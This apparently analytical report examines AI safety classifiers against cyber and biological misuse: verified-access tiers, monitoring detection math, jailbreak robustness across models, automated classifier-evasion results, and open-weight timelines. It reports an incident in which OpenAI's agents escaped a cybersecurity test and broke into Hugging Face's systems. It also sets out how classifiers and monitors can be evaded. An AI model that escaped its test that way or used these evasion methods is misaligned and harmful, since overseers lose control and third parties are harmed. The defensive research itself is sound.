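
- **Defense Access** covers investigating incidents, analysing malware and finding vulnerabilities. Many companies should qualify, and so may individual researchers with a record of reporting flaws. Anthropic aims to answer within a few days.
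- **Red Team Access** adds penetration testing and simulated attacks on systems that the user has permission to test. Only organisations can apply, and the review may take weeks. The classifiers still block the most destructive actions, such as deploying ransomware.
- **Specialized Access** has the fewest blocks. It is for a small group of organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids and flight software, and Anthropic vets them together with the US government.

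Anthropic tested the effect on Claude Opus 5.5 with ten challenges in which a model has to plan and carry out a cyber operation in several stages. It ran each challenge five times at each setting:

| Access | Trials blocked at some point | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The public classifiers stopped every trial, though no one was reported to be trying to get past them. With Red Team Access, the model completed 68% of the trials, which shows how much the classifiers block for everyone else. Defense Access is meant for defensive work, but the model still completed four trials under it, finishing some multi-stage operations without triggering a block. This shows a risk of loosening the rules, because an attacker who obtained a Defense account would start with a modest advantage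 before attempting any jailbreak.

The benefits for defenders appear to be large. Between April and July 2026, Glasswing partners used Mythos models to find at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities in their own systems. Anthropic found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. According to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*, the company thinks the true impact is at least five times as high, because only some partners supplied data. These are Anthropic's figures, and they don't show how many flaws the partners would have found with other tools. Still, a rule that blocked everyone would have prevented this work.

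Verified access could also have limited the shutdown in June, when Anthropic switched Fable 5 off for everyone because it didn't know which users were foreign nationals. If it had verified its users' nationality, it could have obeyed the order by cutting off only foreign nationals.

The approach moves much of the risk from the classifier to the vetting. A criminal may steal a verified account, and an employee of a trustworthy company may misuse one. Anthropic can check that a security firm exists, but a classifier can't determine whether the firm has permission to test a particular network. Anthropic therefore requires most participants to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. It exempts organisations already approved to use Fable 5.1 or Mythos 5.1 without data retention, until it introduces a system for storing the data on customers' own infrastructure. Those organisations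 can use looser classifiers without a stored record, which makes misuse harder to discover afterwards.

Vetting also favours large institutions. An independent researcher can't get Red Team Access, even though individuals find many serious flaws. At the highest level, defenders in other countries depend on a review that involves the US government.

Anthropic runs a similar Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals access to models with more permissive safeguards for biology work. Verification should suit this field well, because relatively few people need the most sensitive help and a developer can take its time checking each of them. But a single mistake could do far more harm than in security, where a criminal with a verified account may cause a costly breach. A weapon maker with a verified biology account could get through an entire project without needing a jailbreak.

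## Do the test results carry over to more capable systems?

Only some test results carry over to more capable systems. Most published tests assume that an attacker needs many answers from the model, and most of the attackers in them had modest budgets. As models improve, a few answers may be enough to do serious harm, states have more reason to attack, and software can do more of the search for jailbreaks. The classifiers may also be worse than the main model at interpreting the content they have to judge. Tests from 2025 and 2026 give little sign that greater capability alone makes a model much harder to attack.

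### When a few answers are enough

Greenblatt's case for monitoring depends on attackers needing many queries. If the monitoring detects each harmful query 5% of the time, it catches 99.4% of attackers who need 100 queries, but only 23% of those who need five:

1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%

The last column of this table shows how good the monitoring would have to be to catch 99.4% of attackers again:

| Queries needed for harm | Attackers caught at 5% detection per query | Detection per query needed to catch 99.4% |
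|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 5% |
| 30 | 79% | 16% |
| 10 | 40% | 40% |
| 5 | 23% | 64% |
| 1 | 5% | 99.4% |

If 200 attackers each needed five queries, about 155 would escape, compared with about one if they each needed 100. Slow human review would make this worse, because an attacker who needs five answers could get them all before a reviewer opened the first flagged query. A ban would then come too late, so classifiers that block answers immediately would have to provide nearly all the protection.

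Developers have mostly tested safety classifiers by counting universal jailbreaks, which is the wrong measure if an attacker needs only a few answers. In Anthropic's first bounty, nobody found a universal jailbreak, but nine reports succeeded on more than six of the ten questions.

In a footnote to *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, Greenblatt considers whether one to 30 queries could be dangerous. A model might supply a very good high-level idea, or direct the user to the ideal source online. He thinks such help probably doesn't add much to the risk of bioterrorism, but he calls the question a possible crux.

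Some evidence suggests that biology tasks still take many queries. In laboratory studies by the UK AI Security Institute, novices who interacted more with a model during an experiment were more likely to succeed. This is only a correlation, and persistent people might have done better anyway, but it fits the idea that practical work keeps raising new problems.

AI agents complicate the count because one instruction can set off many steps. The institute found that models given high-level instructions could find the DNA sequences for a design task but still failed to complete the whole design. A classifier that checks every step an agent takes has more chances to detect harm than the number of user messages suggests. However, the agent may finish before anyone can review its work.

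### The exchange about superhuman models

A commenter on Greenblatt's post agreed with his plan for the near term but doubted that it would work indefinitely. The commenter was worried about models that outperform every human expert in a field relevant to weapons. The commenter thought AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, was already better than experts at its task, and that drug discovery systems might similarly become better than people at finding toxic substances. With such a system, even a very broad question about building a weapon might produce real progress, so a handful of missed queries could be dangerous.

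The commenter added that such models would attract stronger attackers. A state can hire human experts, so it gains little by breaking into a model that only matches them, but it would gain much more from a model that can do what no human expert can. The commenter was "somewhat gloomy" about facing better attackers with less room for error, and suspected that developers would eventually have to find a more principled solution or refrain from training such models.

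Greenblatt replied that this seemed right, but the point might come only after AI had radically transformed the world, for example by making all human labour obsolete. People might then not have to deal with the problem themselves. The main exception he named was specialised systems that design drugs, viruses or proteins and do a massive amount of the work from start to finish. He hoped their narrow purpose would allow extra precautions, such as having a person screen every request, but he still found this case "pretty scary overall".

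The reply about timing looks weaker in 2026 than it did in 2024, because models have passed human experts at some tasks long before replacing them at work. By December 2025, every leading model that the UK AI Security Institute tested was better than human experts at troubleshooting biology and chemistry experiments, and the best scored almost 90% higher than the experts. Troubleshooting is still advice that someone has to ask for one problem at a time, so this result doesn't show that a few queries are enough for a biological weapon. The assumption that attackers need many queries will probably fail first in cybersecurity, where one working exploit can do great damage.

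Greenblatt's precaution for design tools, human screening, is affordable only if a tool has few users, and it doesn't cover open-weight tools. Reviewers must also be able to recognise a dangerous design, which becomes harder when the tool's capabilities exceed their expertise.

### Attackers with larger budgets

The commenter's point about states matters because most published tests provide little evidence about attackers with that much money. Anthropic's bounties offered at most $45,000 for a jailbreak. FAR.AI estimates that a random search against the best-protected models would cost at least $14,200. That would deter an amateur, but an agency with $10 million could pay for about 700 such searches at that price.

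A state's resources also weaken the other safeguards. A state can get its agents past identity checks by issuing them genuine passports. It can also employ biologists to check the model's answers, so the answers don't have to be reliable. The argument that bans and identity checks make up for breakable classifiers is therefore strongest for novices and weakest for states.

### Whether capability brings robustness

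More capable models might be harder to jailbreak because they better understand what a user is trying to do. Davies recalls that people expected this when he was entering the field. In 2024, Greenblatt thought it plausible that the first dangerously powerful models would be considerably more robust by default, though he was very uncertain.

The best-known evidence against this comes from a competition that the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Gray Swan ran in March and April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents based on 22 models to break their rules, for example by disclosing a patient's medical records. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

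The institute then compared each model's resistance to a selected set of these attacks with its score on GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test. Differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). For instance, o3-mini and o4-mini were about equally capable, but attacks on them succeeded at substantially different rates. More time to reason made Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly more robust but hardly helped o3-mini.

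A second competition found almost the same relationship. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. The attackers hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email. Their success rate ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation between success rate and GPQA score was −0.31 (R² of about 0.096).

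This correlation was not statistically significant, but 13 models are too few to rule out a stronger one. The approximate 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.74 to 0.29, so the data are consistent with anything from a fairly strong benefit of capability to a slight disadvantage.

Capability may matter more within one developer's models. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time on Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% on the more capable Sonnet 4.5, and 0.5% on Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three. Differences between developers were larger and did not follow capability. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on GPQA, but attacks succeeded almost twice as often on Gemini. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that robustness depends more on the model family and how its developer trained it than on capability.

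Small open-weight models show a similar pattern. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) compares seven models and finds that larger ones tended to be more robust, but the trend was again not statistically significant. Jailbreaks worked 62% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model but 30.8% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. Adding a reminder to the prompt cut the success rate from 50% to 10% on the Mistral model and from 45% to 5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. That test used only 20 attack prompts per model and did not measure how many harmless requests the reminder caused the models to refuse. Still, it shows that a simple defence can affect robustness more than model size does.

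Davies draws the same conclusion about the strongest commercial systems. He says the effort his team needed rose 40-fold mainly because the companies made targeted investments, for example in separate classifiers. When his team attacked the latest models from different companies, some took about 30 minutes to break and others about five hours.

Both competitions tested whether agents would break rules or follow hidden instructions, so they are only indirect evidence about classifiers for biological weapons. But more basically, if the classifier is separate from the main model, making the main model more capable does not improve the classifier.

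### Stronger models keep more of their ability

A jailbreak that gets past a classifier can greatly reduce the quality of a model's answers, as it did for Claude Opus 4, but the loss is much smaller in newer models. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied 28 jailbreaks to five Claude models and measured the models' scores on five sets of harmless science questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from Anthropic's bounties or from expert red teamers. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best result, as a real attacker would.

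When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its score, while Claude Opus 4.6, given as much time to reason as possible, lost 7.7%. With an average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 still did better on every set of questions than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did without one, so an attacker could get more from jailbreaking the newest model than from using an older one with no safeguards.

Correcting for guessing would probably widen the difference between the models. On four-option questions, a fall from 62% to 42% removes more than half of a model's advantage over guessing, while a fall from 90% to 83% removes about a tenth.

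The loss was greater on tasks that needed more reasoning. Averaged across the models, it was 21.8% on GPQA Diamond and 12% on biology questions that mainly test recall. In a preliminary trial with a version of Opus 4.6 trained not to refuse, some of the jailbreaks cut performance on a longer biology task for agents by 40% on average. Jailbreaks may therefore still interfere with long practical projects. But the universal jailbreaks that the UK institute found for GPT-5.6 did not appear to lower its hacking scores, so developers can't count on this interference either.

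Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude models, and they assume that jailbreaks that reduce a model's performance on harmless questions also reduce it on harmful ones. Most of their jailbreaks fail against Anthropic's current classifiers. They still recommend that developers stop relying on this loss of performance when they argue that a model is safe, because the loss depends on the model, jailbreak and task.

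### Automated attack and defence

One of the most worrying results for classifiers comes from the same study, in which the team ran Boundary Point Jailbreaking, the UK institute's automated technique, against the biology classifier Anthropic was using. With 25 harmful biology prompts, the attacks got past the classifier on 92% to 100% of attempts, depending on which of three Claude models it was guarding. They reduced the models' scores on harmless questions by less than 5%. The attacks that evaded the classifier best did no more damage to the answers than the others.

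This result is stronger evidence about expert attackers than the single vulnerability that participants found in Anthropic's last reported bounty. However, an unblocked prompt may not produce a harmful answer, because the main model may still refuse. Anthropic's own researchers also ran the search, so the result doesn't show whether an outsider could finish such a search before losing the accounts needed for it.

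Developers can automate their defenses too. They can attack their own classifiers without being banned and retrain them on the attacks they find. Cunningham and colleagues list automated red teaming among the ways to improve their training data, and OpenAI already uses large automated searches. In 2024 Greenblatt suggested software that would read jailbreaking forums, test new methods and generate training examples for a person to approve before use. He noted that developers would have to guard against attackers posting false examples to corrupt the training.

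It isn't clear which side gains more from better automation. Suppose a classifier has 50 separate weaknesses, the developer fixes 90% of them, and an attacker's search finds each remaining one with a probability of 20%. Five weaknesses remain, so the attacker's chance of finding at least one is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Suppose better AI doubles the attacker's probability to 40%. If it also lets the developer fix 96% of the weaknesses, two remain and the attacker's chance stays about the same, at 64%. If the developer fixes only 94%, three remain and the chance rises to 78%. A small difference in how thoroughly the developer searches can therefore decide which side benefits.

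Developers can use their newest model to search for attacks before anyone outside the company has access to it. This gives them a temporary advantage, but only if they do the search before release.

### Classifiers that understand less than the model

The UK AI Security Institute warns that a more capable system can be easier to attack unless its defences improve too, because the user and the model may communicate in a way that a weaker monitor doesn't understand. Ball and colleagues' theorem about filters weaker than the model they guard describes an extreme form of this problem.

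Zhu and colleagues found evidence of such a gap in current models. Claude Opus 4.5 could understand some disguised requests that Claude Haiku 4.5, the basis of Anthropic's production classifier, could not. But a classifier can learn to flag a disguise without understanding the request it hides, and Anthropic's classifier blocked most of the 28 jailbreaks nearly every time. A few elaborate ones got through on 52% to 92% of attempts, but they reduced the model's ability by roughly a third. That loss will probably shrink as models improve.

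A more capable monitor might help. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (2025) compares specialised commercial detectors with general-purpose models asked only whether a prompt was harmful. The specialised products recognised known jailbreak patterns but often missed nearly all plainly worded harmful prompts. GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did better overall. But in Anthropic's tests, classifiers trained for one restricted category beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet given only instructions. Specialised training seems to work well for content like the training examples, while general ability matters more for unfamiliar content. *The Bitter Lesson* covered only single text prompts and ignored the models' answers. A newer benchmark, *BELLS-O*, compares 28 systems on detection, false positives, speed and price, which can help developers judge whether a larger monitor is worth using.

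A model can recognize that a request is harmful and still answer it. In the 2025 comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered up to 30% of the queries it had correctly identified as harmful, and Mistral Large answered more than half. This is a reason to use probes, which may detect harm from the main model's activations even when that model answers.

Probes should also narrow the gap because they use the main model's internal representation of the text, but they have to learn from labelled examples. For their probe on Claude Sonnet 4, Cunningham and colleagues took the labels from a classifier built from Sonnet 4, although simpler labels worked about as well. If a future model produces dangerous content that neither people nor other models can recognise, nobody can label it reliably, and the probe may never learn to detect it.

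Combining a probe with a weaker classifier can also bring back part of the gap. Suppose the probe in Anthropic's production system correctly gives a harmful exchange a logit of 4, while the classifier misunderstands it and gives −5. With the system's weights, the final logit is:

0.55 × 4 + 0.45 × (−5) = −0.05

This is a probability of harm just below 50%, even though the probe alone gave 98%, so a system with a 50% threshold would let the exchange through. Developers will therefore have to reconsider such weights as the main model becomes more capable than the classifier.

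If a developer lets customers train a model further, they could widen the gap between the model and its monitors by adding knowledge that the monitors lack. Greenblatt suggests offering further training only under large corporate contracts.

### What can be extrapolated

The engineering improvements should carry over to stronger models. Judging an answer together with its prompt will remain useful, and a lightweight first check will still save computation. Experts will probably also keep finding jailbreaks, because they have done so through several generations of models and defences.

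The measured levels of protection carry over much less well. A new automated tool could reduce the UK institute's seven hours of expert effort even if the classifier stayed the same. Anthropic's rate of vulnerabilities per thousand queries comes from questions chosen for a long weapons project. Neither figure predicts how often someone will get a single dangerous answer from a much stronger model.

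Repeated competitions could help track changes over time. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the contest on hidden instructions had six rounds between late 2025 and August 2026. Dziemian and colleagues planned to use new scenarios and the latest models each time, which keeps the test current but makes the rounds hard to compare. A lower attack success rate could mean better defences or scenarios that are harder to attack. Including some old models and scenarios in every round would help distinguish these explanations.

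A direct test would pair the same classifier with several models of increasing capability, then pair the strongest model with classifiers of different sizes, with and without probes. Expert teams would attack each combination with the same tools and adapt after every failure. The testers could make a harmless topic the restricted category so that specialists could check the answers safely. They would record how long the attackers took to get the first useful answer and to find a universal jailbreak, and how many accounts the attackers would have lost.

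Such a test would be practical. If times to success vary as widely as they would in a random search, about 33 independent searches per system would give an 80% chance of detecting a doubling in the average time. If the averages were seven and 14 hours, comparing two systems would take about 700 hours of expert work, less than half the estimated time that participants spent attacking Anthropic's production system. If attackers succeeded faster against a more capable main model with the same classifier, today's results would overstate the protection for future models. If adding a probe removed the difference in attack times, developers would have good evidence that classifiers can keep up with the models they guard.

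## How soon does the problem have to be solved?

Safety classifiers have to work by the time the models they guard give attackers real uplift, meaning a better chance of causing serious harm than other available tools offer. Models probably already give attackers this uplift for cyberattacks. The evidence for biological weapons is mixed. Developers have acted since 2025 as if their models might help a novice build one, but the largest laboratory trial so far found no clear effect. In both fields, classifiers can delay misuse only for a limited time, because other developers publish the weights of nearly as capable models within months.

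### The thresholds that developers set

Many developers decide when they need stronger safeguards by defining capability thresholds, which are descriptions of dangerous things a model might be able to do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, counts twelve companies with published policies of this kind. Three thresholds matter most for classifiers:

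| Threshold | What the model can do | What the company requires | First model treated as reaching it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use one | Safeguards that withstand persistent attempts at misuse, and protection of the weights against most thieves | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 |
| OpenAI, High level for biology | Give novices meaningful help with creating a known threat | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm before release | ChatGPT agent, July 2025 |
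| OpenAI, Critical level for cybersecurity | Find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step | Stronger safeguards, which apply during development as well as at release | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 |

The two biology thresholds are about novices. The cybersecurity threshold is broader, because a model that needs no skilled guidance could make a novice about as dangerous as an expert.

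Anthropic also has a higher threshold for novel weapons that could do far more damage than past ones. It focuses on attackers working in teams with expert members and moderate resources. In September 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the threshold for known weapons but not the higher one.

By the developers' own rules, the deadline for biology passed in 2025, but both of the 2025 decisions were precautions. Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but had not established that it had. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm. The companies acted when they were no longer confident that their models were safe without extra protection, which may have been well before the models became dangerous.

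The cybersecurity decision was firmer. After further tests, OpenAI said it believed that Astra met the Critical threshold.

Neither company's threshold specifies how much expert effort a classifier has to withstand. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, says there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, or how much stronger they should get as models improve. A company can therefore meet its own deadline with a classifier that an expert team could break in a day.

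A developer can also postpone its deadline by holding a model back. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave two reasons for tying the pace of development to its safeguards. One was early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. The other was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to release, and it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra.

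Much of this work concerns what models do without authorisation rather than jailbreaks. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* argues that this is the right priority. Its author expects classifiers to remain the basic plan against misuse through a developer's service, but considers such misuse relatively unimportant. The author thinks stolen weights and models with harmful aims of their own are much larger problems, which companies are much further from solving.

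### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that the biology deadline may not have arrived. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The first group could use any of the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what unguarded models could add.

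Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They attempted five tasks that together approximate the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff taught them safety and gave them objectives, but no instructions for the experiments.

Four people with AI models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a rate with models of about 1.6% to 17%. The trial therefore can't rule out that models make novices much less likely to succeed, or that they more than double novices' chances.

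The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial with an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2% would need about 630 people, roughly four times as many as this one had.

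Other results from the trial favour the models. With models, 68.8% of participants succeeded in keeping human cells alive and growing, compared with 55.3% without, and they succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the model group completed the step. Pooling all the tasks, the team estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison.

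Mid-2025 models probably gave novices modest help at the laboratory bench. An enormous effect is unlikely, but a doubling is quite possible and would matter a great deal if many people were trying.

### Whether the result still holds

Written tests had suggested much more uplift. Before the trial, OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities (METR, 2026). The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with those who had only the internet. That effect is clear (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), but recovering a virus takes more than a feasible plan.

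How long the trial's result stays reassuring depends on why the models helped so little. Laboratory work may need manual skill that text can't teach. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. If lack of manual skill was the main barrier, better models may not remove it soon.

The other possibility is that the models were often wrong. Hong and colleagues saw frequent mistakes in DNA sequences and in the choice of materials. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the research organisation RAND later analysed the participants' conversations. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, they found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only barrier. A more accurate model could remove the barrier of incorrect advice without the user learning anything new. The leading models of late 2026 are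 several generations newer than those in the trial, and no comparable trial has tested them.

Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made the project easier, but they were novices with four hours of training in using AI models, and some barely used the models. A trained scientist can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and real suspects may not be novices. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

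Some writers think waiting for proof of uplift would be a mistake. Noahpinion's *AI biosecurity* argues that the AI ability that matters is the one that will exist by the time society has built its defences. Classifiers take time to build, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* attributes the most robust safeguards to more than a year of steady investment. Suppose a developer needs 18 months to build good classifiers and real uplift arrives in 12 months. If the developer starts now, it will be six months late, while waiting for the uplift to appear would make it 18 months late, plus the time a new trial takes to confirm the uplift.

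This is a strong argument for building safeguards early, but a weaker one for running them at their strictest setting. A developer can have a classifier ready and tighten it when the evidence changes, which would disrupt legitimate research less in the meantime.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Once an open-weight model can do the same dangerous work as a model guarded by a classifier, attackers can use it without any classifier, so the guarded model's classifier adds little protection against that work. The classifier can therefore delay attackers at most until an open-weight model catches up.

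Several groups have estimated this delay. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compares models on an index that combines many tests of general ability. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares them on short hacking tasks and on long simulated attacks against computer networks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a separate comparison for cybersecurity. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measures how long a person would need to do the offensive cyber tasks that models can complete.

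| Measurement | Ability | Delay of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months on average |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Long simulated attacks | Just under 7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Offensive cyber tasks | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its figures suggest that the gap was narrowing. Epoch AI's October figure is at the upper end of AISI's later range, but the two groups use different tests, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

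Suppose the delay is L months and attackers have a working jailbreak of the guarded model on a share s of days. The time for which the classifier keeps the ability out of reach is then:

protected time = L × (1 − s)

In Anthropic's forecast for public universal jailbreaks, s is at most 10 to 20%. The protected time is then 3.2 to 3.6 months if L is four months, and 5.6 to 6.3 months if L is seven months. Reducing s from 20% to 10% adds about 12 days in the first case and three weeks in the second, while lengthening L from four months to seven adds more than two months. Once a classifier is fairly good, the date therefore depends more on other developers' publishing decisions than on further improving the classifier.

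The formula can overstate the protection classifiers provide, because it treats every day without a public jailbreak as fully protected, even though an expert who finds a private jailbreak gets access at once. A cyberattacker may also need only a few hours with the model, so even a short gap in protection could be enough for an attack.

### What the delay implies for particular models

OpenAI began releasing Astra in September 2026. If open-weight models lag four to seven months behind, one would match Astra's hacking ability between January and April 2027. Two closed models from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had ever measured. With the same lag, open-weight models should have matched those two between August and November 2026.

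Open-weight models may not have reproduced these jumps, and AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether they will. Epoch AI's October comparison found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six to seven months behind the best closed models. Six to seven months before publication was March or April, around the time of the jumps, so the comparison doesn't show whether open-weight models have reproduced them.

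Open-weight models are already useful for some attacks. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the updates. It did so for six releases at roughly $1,000 each. No classifier at Anthropic or OpenAI could have prevented this.

For biology, the calculation gives a much earlier date. Claude Opus 4 came out in May 2025, and Epoch AI estimated later that year that open-weight models were about three months behind. With a delay of three to four months, an open-weight model would have matched its general ability by August or September 2025. If Claude Opus 4 could give novices serious help with a biological weapon, they have probably had access to similar help without classifiers for more than a year. If it couldn't, Anthropic acted before the deadline, and the important question is which later model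 is the first that can.

This inference requires caution because a model can match another in general ability and still know less about dangerous biology. AISI says its cyber results support no conclusions about other abilities. Developers of open-weight models could also remove hazardous biology from their training data, which would lengthen the delay in biology, where it matters most.

The estimates assume that companies near the frontier keep publishing their weights and that nobody steals the weights of a closed model, since theft would reduce the delay to zero. They also assume that attackers can afford to run the models, which they probably can. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost $46 with GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with about $85 for the Claude models.

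Specialised biology models may not fit this pattern. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to write complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. These models can be fairly small, so an attacker might not have to wait for an open-weight copy of a leading chatbot.

### Using the delay

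A few months of protection are useful if defenders use the time. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", a brief period in which defenders can find and fix weaknesses before offensive abilities become widely available. AISI similarly describes the open-weight delay as time to prepare. On this view, a classifier has to withstand attacks only until defenders have fixed the flaws that the guarded model could find.

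However, defenders and attackers work at different speeds. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes Papadatos, a critic of open release, who says that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Clem Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, argues that open models help defenders too, and his company used GLM-5.2 to defend itself during the July attack. Both can be right, since a well-staffed technology company can start using a new model much faster than a hospital.

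The same delay helps less in biology. A software company can fix a flaw within days, but as Noahpinion points out, nobody can make the human body nearly invulnerable. Vaccines, better detection and cleaner indoor air take years to develop and install. A classifier that delays attackers by four months might protect a browser from an exploit, but it would barely improve society's readiness for a new pathogen.

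### The least protected provider

An attacker can switch to a closed model with weaker safeguards before an open-weight model catches up. If a competitor's model matches the guarded one after two months and the competitor's safeguards cost a few hundred dollars to break, the strong classifier delays the attacker by two months rather than the four to seven an open-weight model would take to catch up.

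FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards in July 2026 to strengthen the weakest providers' safeguards. Version 1.0 defines a set of popular jailbreak techniques, along with systematic ways of combining them, that any leading model should withstand. The group included only attacks that other developers already defend against, so a company can't object that the standard is impossible to meet. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI systems or use it to decide which models to test most thoroughly.

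The standard is a minimum, and FAR.AI says meeting it doesn't certify a model as secure. If every provider met the standard, novices would lose their easiest way to get dangerous outputs from a closed model. How soon they could get such outputs would again depend on how long open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones.

### Laws, accords and proposals

Several laws that affect safeguards have taken effect or will soon. California's law on frontier AI took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models already have to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. None of these laws specifies how long a classifier has to withstand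 an expert attacker. They mostly require companies to write down their own standards and follow them.

The voluntary agreements are looser. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a legally unenforceable White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The Next Web reports that a separate voluntary White House framework reviews certain closed models for cyber risk but doesn't cover open-weight ones. That would leave out the models whose release nobody can reverse, while covering those whose developers can still fix their safeguards.

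Critics want firmer rules that take effect before an attack. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) calls for clear triggers for action and argues that voluntary safeguards aren't enough. The GovAI report recommends that companies strengthen safeguards as uplift rises, even between thresholds, and report separately on each way of accessing a model. Separate reporting could have exposed the missing classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms much sooner.

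OpenAI has proposed tying the deadline to capability. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds, as People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports. They suggest measuring capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) notes that the proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what governments would do. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories. Further training could also make a model better at hacking without changing its perplexity much, so perplexity alone would be a poor trigger for cyber safeguards.

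### Facts that would change the date

Forecasts are easier to make for cyberattacks than for biology. According to The Decoder, Lyptus Research found that the length of offensive tasks models can complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. GPT-5.3 Codex, from February 2026, could handle tasks that take a person 3.1 hours, or 10.5 hours with a larger computing budget. If the trend continued for a year, the figures would rise by a factor of about 4.3:

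2^(12/5.7) ≈ 4.3

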